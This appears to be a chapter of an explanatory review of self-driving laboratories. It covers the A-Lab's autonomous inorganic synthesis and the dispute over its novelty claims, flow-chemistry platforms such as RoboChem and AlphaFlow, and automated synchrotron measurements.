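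### Choosing targets and writing recipes

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe the 17-day campaign in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The campaign's targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals with energies calculated from quantum mechanics. In these calculations, a compound is considered stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Stable compounds form the convex hull, the lower boundary of a graph of energy against composition. A compound's distance above the hull, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, shows how unstable it is.

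A program selected compounds that were on the hull or less than 10 meV per atom above it and had no entry in the main database of experimentally determined inorganic structures. It excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, and compositions in two collections of published results. Of the 432 remaining candidates, 146 should be stable in air, where the A-Lab handles its samples. The researchers picked 57 of these for which they could easily get precursors.

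For each target, a machine-learning model proposed up to five recipes. It drew on 33,343 synthesis procedures that software had extracted from 24,304 publications. The first recipe used the most common precursor for each element. The model based the others on the precursors used for similar compounds, much as a chemist might. With one magnesium nickel phosphate, for example, it found a similar barium magnesium phosphate, kept two of its three precursors and replaced the third, barium carbonate, with nickel oxide.

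A second model predicted a temperature for each recipe. The team averaged the predictions for each target so that all its recipes could share a furnace.

### Mixing, heating and grinding

Three robot arms carry samples between fixed stations, and every move is programmed in advance, so the A-Lab is purpose-built automation. A sample goes through these steps:

1. An automatic balance dispenses the precursors into a plastic vial containing ten small ceramic balls.
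2. The machine adds ethanol, and a centrifuge mixes the contents for nine minutes. The powders are now a slurry, which an automated pipette can transfer to a heat-resistant cup called a crucible. The ethanol then evaporates at 80°C.
3. An arm on a rail loads the crucibles into one of four furnaces, each of which holds up to eight. The furnace heats them slowly to 300°C, then faster to the chosen temperature, and holds them there for four hours.
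4. After the samples cool, a dispenser drops a larger ceramic ball into each crucible, and a shaker grinds the contents to powder. The team had to build the shaker from scratch.
5. An arm tips the powder through a steel mesh onto a holder, flattens it with a plastic disc and puts it in an X-ray machine for an eight-minute scan.

Adding ethanol let the engineers handle the powder as a liquid for part of the process, but they still had to handle it dry at the start and end.

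People load the vials, crucibles and precursors before a campaign, refill the powders, wash the used X-ray holders and deal with faults. Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, Szymanski and colleagues recorded an average fault rate of 3.9%. Mechanical problems, such as an arm failing to pick something up, made up 89% of the faults. A fault stops one task until a person intervenes, but the other stations keep working.

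### Automated X-ray identification

A solid-state reaction often produces a mixture of phases, or distinct crystalline substances. X-ray diffraction identifies them by the angles at which they scatter X-rays. A protein crystallographer rotates a single crystal and records a separate spot for each direction of scattering. But a powder contains countless tiny crystals pointing every way, so its pattern reduces to a single row of peaks. Peaks from different phases can overlap, and different structures can produce almost identical patterns.

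The A-Lab's software interprets the pattern in two stages. First, a neural network suggests which phases are present. The team trained a separate version for each target on simulated patterns of known compounds containing the same elements, with 200 variations per compound to imitate impurities, strain and other imperfections. The network makes 100 predictions, each with a random half of its connections switched off. The software chooses the most frequent prediction and uses the share of predictions that agree as a measure of confidence. It had no measured patterns for the targets, so it used patterns simulated from their calculated structures.

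Next, a program carries out Rietveld refinement. It calculates the pattern that the suggested phases should produce, then adjusts their proportions, atomic spacings and particle sizes until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The result includes each phase's share of the sample by weight. If the target makes up more than half, the A-Lab counts the synthesis as a success and stops work on that target.

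Refinement normally requires an expert, because a poor choice of phases can still give a passable fit. The program used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to learn which parameters to adjust. It was trained on just eight measured patterns, all from samples of the same compound, and the team tested it on three simple mixtures. Where the automated fit was poor, the researchers analysed the pattern by hand.

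Mistakes at this stage also affect later experiments. A false success ends the search for a target too early, and a misidentified by-product means the software chooses the next recipe using wrong information.

### ARROWS3 and the pairwise rule

If none of the literature-based recipes works, an algorithm called ARROWS3 takes over. It tries to identify the reactions that used up the ingredients before the target could form, whereas a Bayesian optimiser would look for a statistical trend in the yields.

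ARROWS3 assumes that solids react two at a time, since grains usually meet in pairs. It first repeats a failed recipe at a temperature 300°C lower to see what forms early on. From the products, it infers which pairs reacted and adds them to a database that serves all the A-Lab's targets. It then looks for precursors that avoid the unhelpful reactions and leave a large driving force for the last step:

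Driving force = (energy of the reacting phases − energy of the target) ÷ number of atoms

If early reactions release most of the available energy, little remains to form the target, and the last step may be too slow to finish.

The algorithm also skips duplicate experiments. If two sets of precursors form the same intermediate phases at low temperature, ARROWS3 assumes they will behave identically at higher temperatures and continues with only one of them. This rule and the database of pairwise reactions together cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80%. The rule can fail when part of the sample melts, because atoms then move freely and more than two phases can react at once.

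The search for a recipe for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, shows how this works:

1. Four literature-based recipes at 1,100°C gave glassy samples with little of the target, probably because they had melted.
2. At 800°C, all four formed calcium phosphate, Ca₃(PO₄)₂, and iron phosphate, FePO₄. The driving force from these to the target was only 8 meV per atom.
3. ARROWS3 looked for combinations that might not form iron phosphate. There are two common iron oxides and two ammonium phosphates, and it had not yet seen two of the four possible pairings react. It tried a recipe with each at 800°C.
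4. One recipe behaved like the earlier ones. The other, which combined Fe₃O₄ with (NH₄)₂HPO₄, gave X-ray peaks that matched no known phase.
5. At 900°C, the first of these recipes had barely changed, but the Fe₃O₄ recipe contained a new intermediate, CaFe₃P₃O₁₃. This can react with leftover calcium oxide: 2 CaFe₃P₃O₁₃ + CaO → 3 CaFe₂P₂O₉. The driving force was 77 meV per atom, almost ten times as large.
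6. At 1,000°C, the Fe₃O₄ recipe gave a sample that was 75% target, and the search stopped after 13 experiments.

### Thirty-six of 57 targets

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days and made 36 of its 57 target compounds (63%). Only about 30% of the recipes produced their target, so it was important to try several for each compound.

Literature-based recipes produced 30 of the 36 targets that the lab made. ARROWS3 improved the yield for nine targets, including six that the earlier recipes had failed to make at all. As in Adam's search for yeast genes, recorded knowledge accounted for most of the results, and the closed loop added a smaller number of harder cases.

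The 17 failures had several causes:

| Cause | Targets | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reactions | 11 | A step with a driving force below 50 meV per atom did not finish |
| Evaporation | 1 | Part of the phosphate precursor escaped as the sample heated up |
| Melting | 1 | The sample became a glass instead of a crystal |
| Errors in the calculated energies | 3 | The target was probably less stable than the database indicated |
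| Known instability | 1 | More stable compounds formed, as the calculations predicted |

Chemists have standard remedies for slow reactions, such as higher temperatures, longer heating, or regrinding and reheating the product. ARROWS3 could not choose any of these, so the researchers tried them on the 11 slow targets and made two. Y₃Ga₃In₂O₁₂ formed at a higher temperature, and Mg₃NiO₄ formed after they ground the earlier product by hand and reheated it. Counting these two would raise the success rate to 67%. Both remedies are routine enough for purpose-built equipment, and Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding them to the A-Lab.

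### The dispute over what the A-Lab had made

The paper's original title was *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and its abstract reported "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets". Ceder told Popular Science (*Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*) that he had not expected the system to do so well on "the synthesis of novel compounds".

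A group led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London criticized the A-Lab's results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), posted as a preprint on 8 January 2024 and published in final form in March. They examined 43 compounds, the original 41 plus the two that had needed manual work. They praised the robotics and the choice of recipes but concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

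Their main objection concerned disorder. The Materials Project describes crystals in which every atom has a definite position, but in real crystals two similar elements often share a set of positions at random. In the predicted crystal of Mg₃NiO₄, for example, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, and this order should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21°. The A-Lab's sample had no such peak. Its atomic spacing was about a quarter of the way from that of magnesium oxide to that of nickel oxide, as expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel, a kind of mixture chemists had studied for years.

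In other cases, X-ray diffraction could hardly show whether the product was ordered or disordered. The two forms of MgTi₂NiO₆ have nearly identical patterns, and the known disordered form, with a trace of nickel oxide, fitted the data well. Five of the claimed compounds, all containing lead and antimony, matched disordered materials that chemists had described in the 1980s.

The original paper had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes, with the target making up more than half the sample. (This list is different from the corrected list of 36.) Leeman and colleagues found one or more of four problems in all but one of them:

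- For 24 compounds, there was no evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known.
- For 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measurements very poorly, often missing strong peaks.
- For eight, the team had fitted the data with a different structure from the one predicted.
- Three were correctly identified but already in the database of known structures.

The exception was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound in the ARROWS3 example, but it was not new either by the time the paper appeared. After the A-Lab team first submitted its paper, mineralogists published an article reporting that they had found the compound in nature and named it crocobelonite.

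Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they did not claim that their own fits were definitive. They argued that the A-Lab team had the burden of showing that known materials could not explain each pattern. They also noted that chemists normally make a nearly pure sample of a new compound and measure its composition, whereas the A-Lab accepted any sample in which the target compound appeared to make up more than half of the material.

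The A-Lab team replies in the corrected paper that its calculations cannot represent a position shared by two elements. The team therefore counts a synthesis as successful if the product is an ordered or partly disordered version of the target, with the same overall composition and crystal structure. The researchers also refined all the patterns again by hand. They report that in each of the 36 remaining cases, they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target.

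Szymanski and colleagues' *Author Correction* acknowledges that readers could misinterpret the claims of novelty, and explains that "new" was supposed to mean new to the prediction platform. The paper's new title refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The correction removes one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. A re-analysis of the other 40 reported successes confirmed 36. The remaining four were inconclusive because known phases could also explain their X-ray patterns. Independent reviewers checked this re-analysis.

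### What survives the correction

The A-Lab ran hundreds of powder experiments with little human help, and nobody in the dispute denied this. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that the record supports the claim of automated synthesis, but that the correction limits the claims about the novelty and identity of the materials.

The evidence does not support the claim that the A-Lab discovered dozens of new materials. The explanation that "new" meant new to the platform is hard to reconcile with the original title and abstract, which most readers would have taken to mean new to science. For many of the targets, the corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions. It lists none for a few, including CaNi(PO₃)₄, but Leeman and colleagues point out that this compound's diffraction pattern would be almost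 identical to that of a known nickel phosphate without calcium.

The figure of 36 out of 57 is a reasonable measure of how often the A-Lab could make a requested composition in roughly the right structure. It is a poor measure of how often predicted new crystals are real, because making a known disordered material can count as a success.

A stricter test gave a much lower success rate. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds from public databases by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. Four formed previously unreported ordered structures, though one differed from the prediction. Ten others formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal, which might have counted as successes under the A-Lab's definition. The two success rates are not directly comparable because most of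 these targets were metallic compounds, while the A-Lab's were mainly oxides and phosphates. Predictions can also be much more reliable within a well-understood family of compounds. In an earlier study that Di Gianluca and colleagues cite, 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed as expected.

The A-Lab made its samples in 17 days, but more than two years passed between the original paper and the correction. Better X-ray analysis, more measurements and a more thorough literature search before the team announced its results would have helped, whereas faster robots would not have shortened the delay.

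### Night shifts and the claim of 100-fold speed

The A-Lab runs overnight, but it still needs people. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a precursor runs out, the system sends a graduate student an email and a Slack message, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem remotely.

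In the early days, the other equipment had no way to start one of the machines, so Ceder's team attached a fake finger that the robots could use to press its button. A humanoid robot could have pressed the button itself, but the fake finger was a much simpler solution.

Sisson reports that the A-Lab "iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher". Berkeley Lab made a narrower claim in 2023, that the A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as a person, and repeated it in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for high impact science* (2025). Berkeley Lab also put the A-Lab's capacity at 100 to 200 samples a day, which implies that a person processes about two.

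Actual use has been well below that capacity. The 17-day campaign averaged 21 samples a day, about ten times the implied human rate. The 2,455 samples over 18 months average four or five a day, presumably including periods when the laboratory was idle or under development.

Processing many samples at once does not make each one faster, because heating a sample in a furnace takes just as long whether a robot or a person prepares it.

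### Later A-Lab experiments

Heating is an especially clear bottleneck in a newer version of the A-Lab, which is sealed in nitrogen to handle materials that air would spoil. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) report that the robots spend about 76 minutes on each sample, including dispensing, mixing, grinding and preparing it for X-rays, while heating takes an average of 21 hours. Two furnaces hold six samples each, so the system can finish at most about 14 a day. More furnaces would raise that limit, but more dexterous robots would not.

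Agents built on GPT-5 used this system to look for lithium compounds that conduct ions well, which could serve as solid electrolytes in batteries. Over 352 samples, the number that combined good conductivity with high purity rose from one of the agents' first 75 proposals (1.33%) to four of their last 75 (5.33%), an increase small enough to be due to chance. The agents explored widely, covering 72% of the possible pairs of the 19 metals in the study.

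People still sealed the X-ray samples with plastic film and carried them to an instrument outside the box. Fei and colleagues say that full automation was technically feasible, but that they kept some manual steps because of cost, reliability and flexibility.

Other projects have adjusted the original process. *Synthetic accessibility and sodium ion conductivity* (2025) describes a search for sodium-ion conductors in which the furnaces held their temperature for 12 hours instead of four, giving slow reactions more time. *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026) describes using the same 12-hour hold while optimising another family of sodium conductors. The researchers also added 10% extra sodium carbonate to replace sodium lost at high temperature.

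For the Precursor Genome, Walters and colleagues applied the pairwise idea on a much larger scale, using the A-Lab to react all 1,035 possible pairs of 46 precursors. The 2023 campaign had identified 88 pairwise reactions. They published the failures along with the successes, which is rare in the scientific literature, and released the raw X-ray data for others to check. Machine-learning researchers now have a consistent set of examples, similar to what the Protein Data Bank provided for protein structures but far smaller. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) uses A-Lab reactions of this kind to predict the temperature at which two powders start to react.

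The project also used new software, called Dara, to identify the products. Human experts graded all 1,950 of its refinements on a three-point scale.

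## Flow chemistry and microfluidics: moving the liquid instead of the container

Most of the A-Lab's moving parts handle containers. Arms lift crucibles, load furnaces and tip out powder. Flow chemistry avoids this by pumping reagents through a tube. The liquid reacts as it passes a heater or a lamp, then runs past a detector. A new experiment may require only a change in pump speed. Microfluidics applies the same idea to channels less than about a millimetre wide.

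The time that the liquid spends in the reactor is its residence time:

Residence time = reactor volume ÷ flow rate

If a pump feeds a 1 mL tube at 0.1 mL per minute, each portion of liquid reacts for 10 minutes. Halving the flow rate doubles the reaction time.

### Mixing, droplets and inline analysis

In a narrow tube the flow is usually laminar, which means that the liquid moves in smooth layers without the eddies that mix a stirred flask. Two reagents flowing side by side then mix by diffusion, the random motion of their molecules. The time they need to cross a width w is roughly:

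t = w² ÷ 2D

D is the diffusion coefficient, about 10⁻⁹ m²/s for a small molecule in water. Such a molecule takes about 5 seconds to diffuse 0.1 mm, but about 14 hours to diffuse 1 cm. A chemist has to stir a flask to avoid that wait, but in a thin enough tube diffusion mixes the liquid without a stirrer. Heat also escapes quickly from a thin tube, and light can reach all of the liquid instead of only the layer nearest the lamp.

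In laminar flow, liquid in the middle of the tube moves faster than liquid near the wall, so some molecules leave early and one experiment mixes with the next. Many systems therefore break the stream into droplets, or into longer plugs called slugs, with gas or an immiscible liquid between them. Each one acts as a tiny moving flask, and drag from the wall mixes the liquid inside by making it circulate.

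Inline analysis means measuring the product in the tube or as it leaves. This works best when the measurement is quick, because a fast reactor is of little help to an optimiser if each result takes months. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that measurements can take anywhere from seconds for a spectrum to years for a material's stability in air.

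### RoboChem

Timothy Noël's group at the University of Amsterdam built RoboChem for photocatalysis, in which a catalyst uses light to drive a reaction. AIhub's *RoboChem* (2024) describes a robotic needle that collects the starting materials and mixes just over half a millilitre for each run. The mixture flows through a reactor lit by powerful LEDs, then into a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer that identifies the products. A Bayesian optimiser uses the result to choose the conditions for the next run.

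The group's *Science* paper, *Automated self-optimization, intensification, and scale-up of photocatalysis in flow* (2024), reports results for 19 molecules. The conditions RoboChem found matched or beat those chemists had found by hand. People still decided what the software could vary, prepared the stock solutions and purified the products.

Noël told AIhub that, by his estimate, RoboChem can optimise the synthesis of ten to twenty molecules in a week, work that would take a PhD student several months. When the group had RoboChem repeat work from four randomly selected papers, it got better yields in about 80% of cases and similar yields in the rest. Some of that gain probably came from optimising the conditions for each molecule separately, since chemists often optimise a reaction for a few molecules and apply the same conditions to similar ones.

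The work's 2023 preprint, *An all-in-one multipurpose robotic platform*, reports up to 550 times the space-time yield (product per unit of reactor volume per unit of time) of batch processes. Moving a reaction from a flask to a brightly lit tube can greatly increase this yield regardless of how the conditions are chosen, so the 550-fold gain does not measure the value of the software. The preprint also reports substantial gains on reactions that other chemists had already optimised in flow, which is better evidence that the software helps.

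### RoboChem-Flex and the $5,000 laboratory

RoboChem's essential parts cost about $50,000, excluding the NMR spectrometer, which cost more than any of them. *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization* (Pilon, Savino and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboChem-Flex, a successor from the same group that costs about $5,000, again excluding an inline instrument. Users assemble it from 3D-printed parts, aluminium frames and Arduino boards, which are cheap controllers common in school electronics. Two modified three-axis robots draw up reagents, and two home-made syringe pumps move slugs through the reactor. A typical run uses 5 to 50 micromoles of material, or a few milligrams of a small molecule.

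Inline analysis can cost far more than the rest of the system, so the University of Amsterdam's *RoboChem Flex* (2026) also presents a cheap module that collects the products in vials. Chemists can then analyse the samples on equipment that several research groups share. The software still chooses the experiments, but the search stops after each batch until someone has taken the vials to the instrument and returned the results. The cheapest version therefore still needs a person to carry containers, which flow was supposed to make unnecessary.

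Pilon and colleagues tested the platform on six problems. One was a light-driven reaction that attaches a trifluoromethyl group, common in drugs, to a ring-shaped molecule. The optimiser could vary eight parameters, including concentration, light intensity and the choice among five catalysts. It began with 15 experiments spread across the possible conditions and reached a 71% yield 13 runs later, with a residence time of two minutes. The remaining runs tested other conditions without improving on this result.

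Chemists had reported 71% in five hours, and 64% in three minutes with a different reactor. The robot's conditions improved on both results, but people had already achieved most of the reduction in time by using better equipment.

The platform can also reuse data from earlier experiments. In a search for conditions to join a carbon atom to a nitrogen atom, the optimiser applied its data from one pair of starting materials to a second pair. It needed only eight experiments on the second pair, and the best conditions gave a 90% yield.

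The reactor tests one set of conditions at a time, so throughput depends on how fast the reaction is. Residence times in the six campaigns went up to 90 minutes, at which a single reactor can finish at most 16 runs a day, even with no time for cleaning or analysis. Setting up new kinds of experiment also takes work, though Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Building Labs* that an AI agent developed operating procedures for RoboChem-Flex under expert supervision.

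### Quantum dots and AlphaFlow

Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University (NC State) makes quantum dots, semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across. They suit flow chemistry unusually well because the colour of light they emit depends on their size, so a spectrometer can assess them through a window in the tube in milliseconds. An early system, the Artificial Chemist, learned to make dots of a chosen colour without being given the recipe, according to the review *Intelligent Systems for Inorganic Nanomaterial Synthesis*. A conference abstract, *Accelerated Materials Discovery Enabled By an End-to-End Autonomous Fluidic Lab*, reports that a fluidic laboratory for such crystals runs more than 100 experiments a day.

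Volk, Epps and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFlow*, took on a harder problem, a synthesis with many steps in which the order matters. The aim was to grow a shell of cadmium sulfide around a cadmium selenide core, one thin layer at a time. The system works on a single droplet of 10 microlitres:

1. Gas pushes the droplet into one of several parallel channels, each with its own reagent. An optical sensor positions the droplet, and a pump injects the reagent into it.
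2. The droplet moves back and forth, which mixes it, and a spectrometer measures it on each pass.
3. After a washing step, a timed pulse of gas cuts off the part of the droplet that contains the washing liquid and sends it to waste.
4. The software updates its model and chooses the next reagent, or discards the droplet if the crystals are no longer detectable.

With four possible liquids at each of 20 steps, there are 4²⁰ sequences, or about a trillion. Volk and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which scores each step partly by what it makes possible later. One neural-network model predicted how much each injection would improve the crystals, and a second model predicted whether it would ruin the droplet. The software simulated the next four steps and chose an injection with a high predicted benefit or high uncertainty. Looking ahead was essential because adding oleylamine, a molecule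 that coats and stabilises the crystals, brings little immediate benefit, but if the sulfide is added without it, the crystals leave the droplet's main liquid.

After 920 injections in 140 droplets, AlphaFlow settled on a five-step cycle. The conventional cycle has seven:

| Recipe | Steps in one cycle |
|---|---|
| Conventional | Oleylamine, sulfide, wash, wash, cadmium, wash, wash |
| AlphaFlow | Oleylamine, sulfide, wash, cadmium, oleylamine |

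Over six cycles, AlphaFlow's recipe moved the crystals' main absorption peak 26 nanometres further than the conventional recipe did, a sign of a thicker shell, and its crystals glowed 5.5 times as brightly. Much of this advantage depended on old starting crystals, which had been in dilute solution for up to several weeks. With these, the conventional recipe stopped adding to the shell after three cycles. With solutions less than two days old, neither recipe stopped early, although AlphaFlow's crystals were still brighter. The software had no information about the usual order of steps, but people had chosen the four liquids and used concentrations already optimised for the conventional recipe.

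In a second campaign, AlphaFlow kept the order of its 20 injections fixed and adjusted the volume and duration of each, for 40 settings in all. It made about 700 injections for each of three sizes of crystal. At 1 to 10 microlitres each, 700 injections use at most 7 mL of reagents, not counting cleaning fluids. The spectrometer took a reading on every pass, so the injections yielded over 9,000 data points.

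Alsaiari (2025) writes in *Intelligent Flow Chemistry*, a thesis from Abolhasani's group, that AlphaFlow uses less than a five-hundredth of the material that conventional methods use and produces as much data as more than 100 researchers. The first figure is plausible, since Volk and colleagues assume that a chemist working in flasks would add 5 mL of reagent at each step, 500 times AlphaFlow's largest injection. The second figure compares data rates, and AlphaFlow's data include repeated measurements of the same droplet, taken every 40 seconds or so. The comparison doesn't reflect that 100 researchers could work on 100 different problems.

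### Measuring while conditions change

A flow reactor normally wastes much of its running time. After the pumps change speed, the old liquid has to leave the tube before the product settles into a steady state. If this takes four residence times, a common allowance, an eight-minute reaction needs 32 minutes of pumping for one result. NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) puts the wait at up to an hour per experiment.

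Abolhasani's group removed most of the wait by slowing the pumps gradually and measuring throughout. Each thin slice of liquid then leaves with a slightly longer reaction time than the one before it. The software has to work out that time, because the flow kept slowing while the slice was inside. Suppose the pump setting at time t corresponds to a residence time of τ₀ + αt. Once the liquid that was in the tube at the start has gone, a slice leaving at time t has spent this long in the reactor:

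τ = (1 − e^(−α)) × (t + τ₀/α)

With τ₀ = 1 minute and α = 0.49, slices of liquid that leave after 10 and 20 minutes have reacted for about 4.7 and 8.5 minutes. One 20-minute run covers every reaction time in between.

The calculation only works if neighbouring slices stay separate. The reactor is a steel tube 0.76 mm wide, and at the diffusion rate given earlier, molecules would need almost five minutes to cross it. The group wound the tube into tight coils with right-angle bends between them. The curves make the liquid swirl across the tube, so it mixes sideways without spreading much lengthwise.

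Delgado-Licona, Alsaiari and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery*, give these figures for 15 runs that produced a starting dataset on cadmium selenide dots:

| | Changing flow | Steady state (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 hours | 73.6 hours |
| Liquid used | 67 mL | 1,046 mL |

The dataset has 234 entries, one for each half-minute of residence time. The system could collect over 900 a day, against about 76 at steady state, excluding the time needed to clean and reheat the reactor between runs. The group calculated the steady-state figures without running all those experiments. More importantly, only the residence time changed within a run, so the 234 entries cover just 15 combinations of the other five settings (the two temperatures and the proportions of the ingredients). The method shows the effect of residence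 time in great detail, but it would offer a much smaller advantage to someone comparing 234 different mixtures.

Accuracy was also slightly lower. In 21 direct comparisons, the emission wavelength measured during a changing flow typically differed from the steady-state value by 4.1 nanometres, compared with a variation of 1.2 nanometres between repeated steady-state runs.

The group used the dataset to train a Bayesian optimiser, which then searched for dots that emit at four target wavelengths. NC State's announcement slightly overstates the results by claiming that the system identified the best candidates on the first try after training. The first tries came within 1.6 to 4.3 nanometres of the targets, and later ones came closer. For the 540-nanometre target, the first try gave 544.3 nanometres and the eighth gave 540.3, with a much purer colour. These ten-experiment searches used ordinary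 steady-state runs, so the time saving applies to the initial dataset and not to the closed loop.

### The Chemputer keeps the flask

The Chemputer, which Lee Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow introduced in 2019, also avoids carrying containers. It performs ordinary batch chemistry in fixed vessels and uses pumps and valves to move liquids between them. Zhang, Wu and colleagues explain in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) that it stores a chemical procedure as a program, separate from the code that describes how a particular machine is connected. In principle, another laboratory can run the same procedure on different hardware by changing only the connection code.

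Many steps that are difficult in a narrow tube are easier in a flask. A reaction can sit overnight, a stirrer can keep solids moving, and the machine can send the contents on to be filtered or evaporated. But throughput is lower, because each flask is occupied until its step finishes, and each reaction uses more reagent. The Chemputer is therefore better suited to making a compound by a known route, although it is not an SDL if it only follows a written procedure. A flow reactor is better for testing many variations of one fast reaction.

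Flow specialists sometimes use containers too. In June 2026, Abolhasani's group and its partners published Flex-Cat, a closed-loop system for reactions between pressurised gases and liquids. According to NC State (2026), it runs them in parallel in miniature batch reactors.

### Solids, slow reactions and purification

Solids are the most obvious problem for flow. A powder that would settle harmlessly in a flask can block a tube less than a millimetre wide, so a flow system could not handle the A-Lab's powders. Many other reactions start with a solid or form one, even from a clear solution. When Pilon and colleagues used RoboChem-Flex for a reaction with enzymes, some of the protein came out of solution and partly clogged the tubing. They found a remedy, but an unattended system has to avoid such faults or detect them. AlphaFlow used gas to cut the droplet partly because nanocrystals could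 clog the membrane in the usual separator. Fewer than 1% of its injections failed, which is a good record for nanocrystals suspended in liquid, but Volk and colleagues still list solids as a weakness of droplet systems.

Slow reactions are a problem because they occupy the reactor. If a reaction takes 20 hours, a tube that holds one experiment at a time gives about one result a day, while a 96-well microplate gives 96. Several of RoboChem-Flex's best results needed reaction times of more than an hour, including 84 minutes to attach an ethyl group to a pyridine ring. In the search for conditions to label a molecule with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, the best ones were at the edge of the permitted range, and Pilon and colleagues suggest that a longer reaction might have worked better.

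Stronger light or higher temperatures can shorten some reactions. Volk and colleagues suggest running more than one droplet at once, and droplets can share a tube if they need the same residence time. But for reactions that cannot be sped up, a rack of small containers is simpler.

Purification is harder to automate in flow than the reaction. After a reaction, chemists usually have to remove the catalyst, leftover reagents and solvent before they can use the product or start the next reaction, a process called work-up. In a flow system, each step has to accept liquid at the rate and in the solvent that the previous step delivers, and a fault in any step stops the whole line. People purified RoboChem's products by hand. Alsaiari describes preparing the NC State quantum dots for detailed analysis outside the flow system, by adding acetone, centrifuging the mixture for ten minutes, redissolving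 the solid and repeating the process.

AlphaFlow shows that some separations can be done in a tube. It added and removed washing liquid for more than 50 steps in a row, although it only had to separate two liquids that do not mix. The review *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* cites AutoSyn as an example of automated multistep synthesis. These systems work because engineers designed each separation for a known type of mixture. A different separation requires another module, or a chemist has to do it by hand.

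### From microlitres to useful amounts

Conditions that work in a tiny reactor may fail in a large one, because a tube twice as wide takes four times as long to mix by diffusion, and light penetrates a smaller fraction of its width. One solution is to run the same tube for longer. RoboChem made larger amounts in the reactor it had used for the search, and the yields of purified product were close to its NMR measurements. The NC State group made 20 mL of each of its four colours of quantum dot in the same way. With a 1.1 mL reactor, making 20 mL takes about 18 minutes at a residence time of one minute, or three hours at ten minutes.

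Four of Pilon and colleagues' campaigns allow a direct comparison between the small runs and larger ones under the best conditions:

| Reaction | Yield, small run | Increase in scale | Yield, larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attaching a trifluoromethyl group | 71% | 8 to 17 times | 70% |
| Attaching an ethyl group | 58% | 40 times | 42% |
| Labelling with deuterium | 70% (± 10) | 8 times | 52% |
| Forming a ring with light | over 99% | 34 times | 80% |

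Purification losses may explain part of the fall in the second and third rows, but not in the last, where the 80% refers to the crude product. Selectivity held up better. The second reaction still gave 94% of the wanted product relative to its main by-product, and the ring-forming reaction still gave almost entirely one of two mirror-image forms. All the larger runs made a millimole or less, typically a few tenths of a gram. That is plenty for testing a possible drug, but a manufacturer can learn little from it about making kilograms.

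Some recipes also transfer from flow to flasks. Volk and colleagues closely reproduced AlphaFlow's optimised conditions in a conventional batch reactor. They warn that this is unlikely to work directly for reactions whose speed depends on how fast the ingredients mix, which gain most from a narrow tube.

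## Synchrotrons and electron microscopes that choose their own measurements

A small spectrometer beside the tube is often enough to analyze a flow reactor's product. Much larger instruments are needed to show how molecules are arranged in a plastic film or where the atoms are in a catalyst particle. A synchrotron feeds intense X-rays to dozens of experimental stations called beamlines. In X-ray scattering, a common technique, the beam passes through a sample and leaves a pattern of rings and spots on a detector. The position of a peak in the pattern gives the spacing of tiny repeated structures, and its height shows how much of the material is ordered. An electron microscope sends electrons through a very thin specimen and can show individual atoms.

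Structural biologists were early to automate both instruments, using synchrotrons for protein crystals and electron microscopes for frozen proteins. Materials scientists have since let software decide where on a sample to measure next.

### Scarce hours under computer control

Many research groups share each beamline, and they apply for time months ahead. In the 2024 fiscal year, users requested about 230,000 hours of beam time at NSLS-II, the synchrotron at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, and got about 88,000. Its operating budget was $164.4 million, or nearly $1,900 for each hour used. According to NSLS-II's *Proposal writing*, visits typically last a few hours or days, and there are three application rounds a year. A group that runs out of time may wait months to finish its measurements.

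The shortage of beam time varies between instruments. The Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron in California, granted 27% of the time requested on one beamline in early 2026 but 94% on another, according to its *General User Proposal Score Statistics*. Neutron beams are scarce too. The Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee approved 268 of 616 requests for the first half of 2026, according to its *Proposal Statistics*.

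These instruments suit automation because computers already control their motors, beams and detectors. People can't stand beside the sample while the X-rays are on, so they already work through a screen. To automate the choice of measurements, software only has to analyse each result and send the next coordinates. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Automatically Steering Experiments Toward Scientific Discovery* (2021) describes a system at NSLS-II in which a program called Bluesky runs the hardware, SciAnalysis turns detector images into numbers, and gpCAM picks the next measurement.

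### How gpCAM picks the next point

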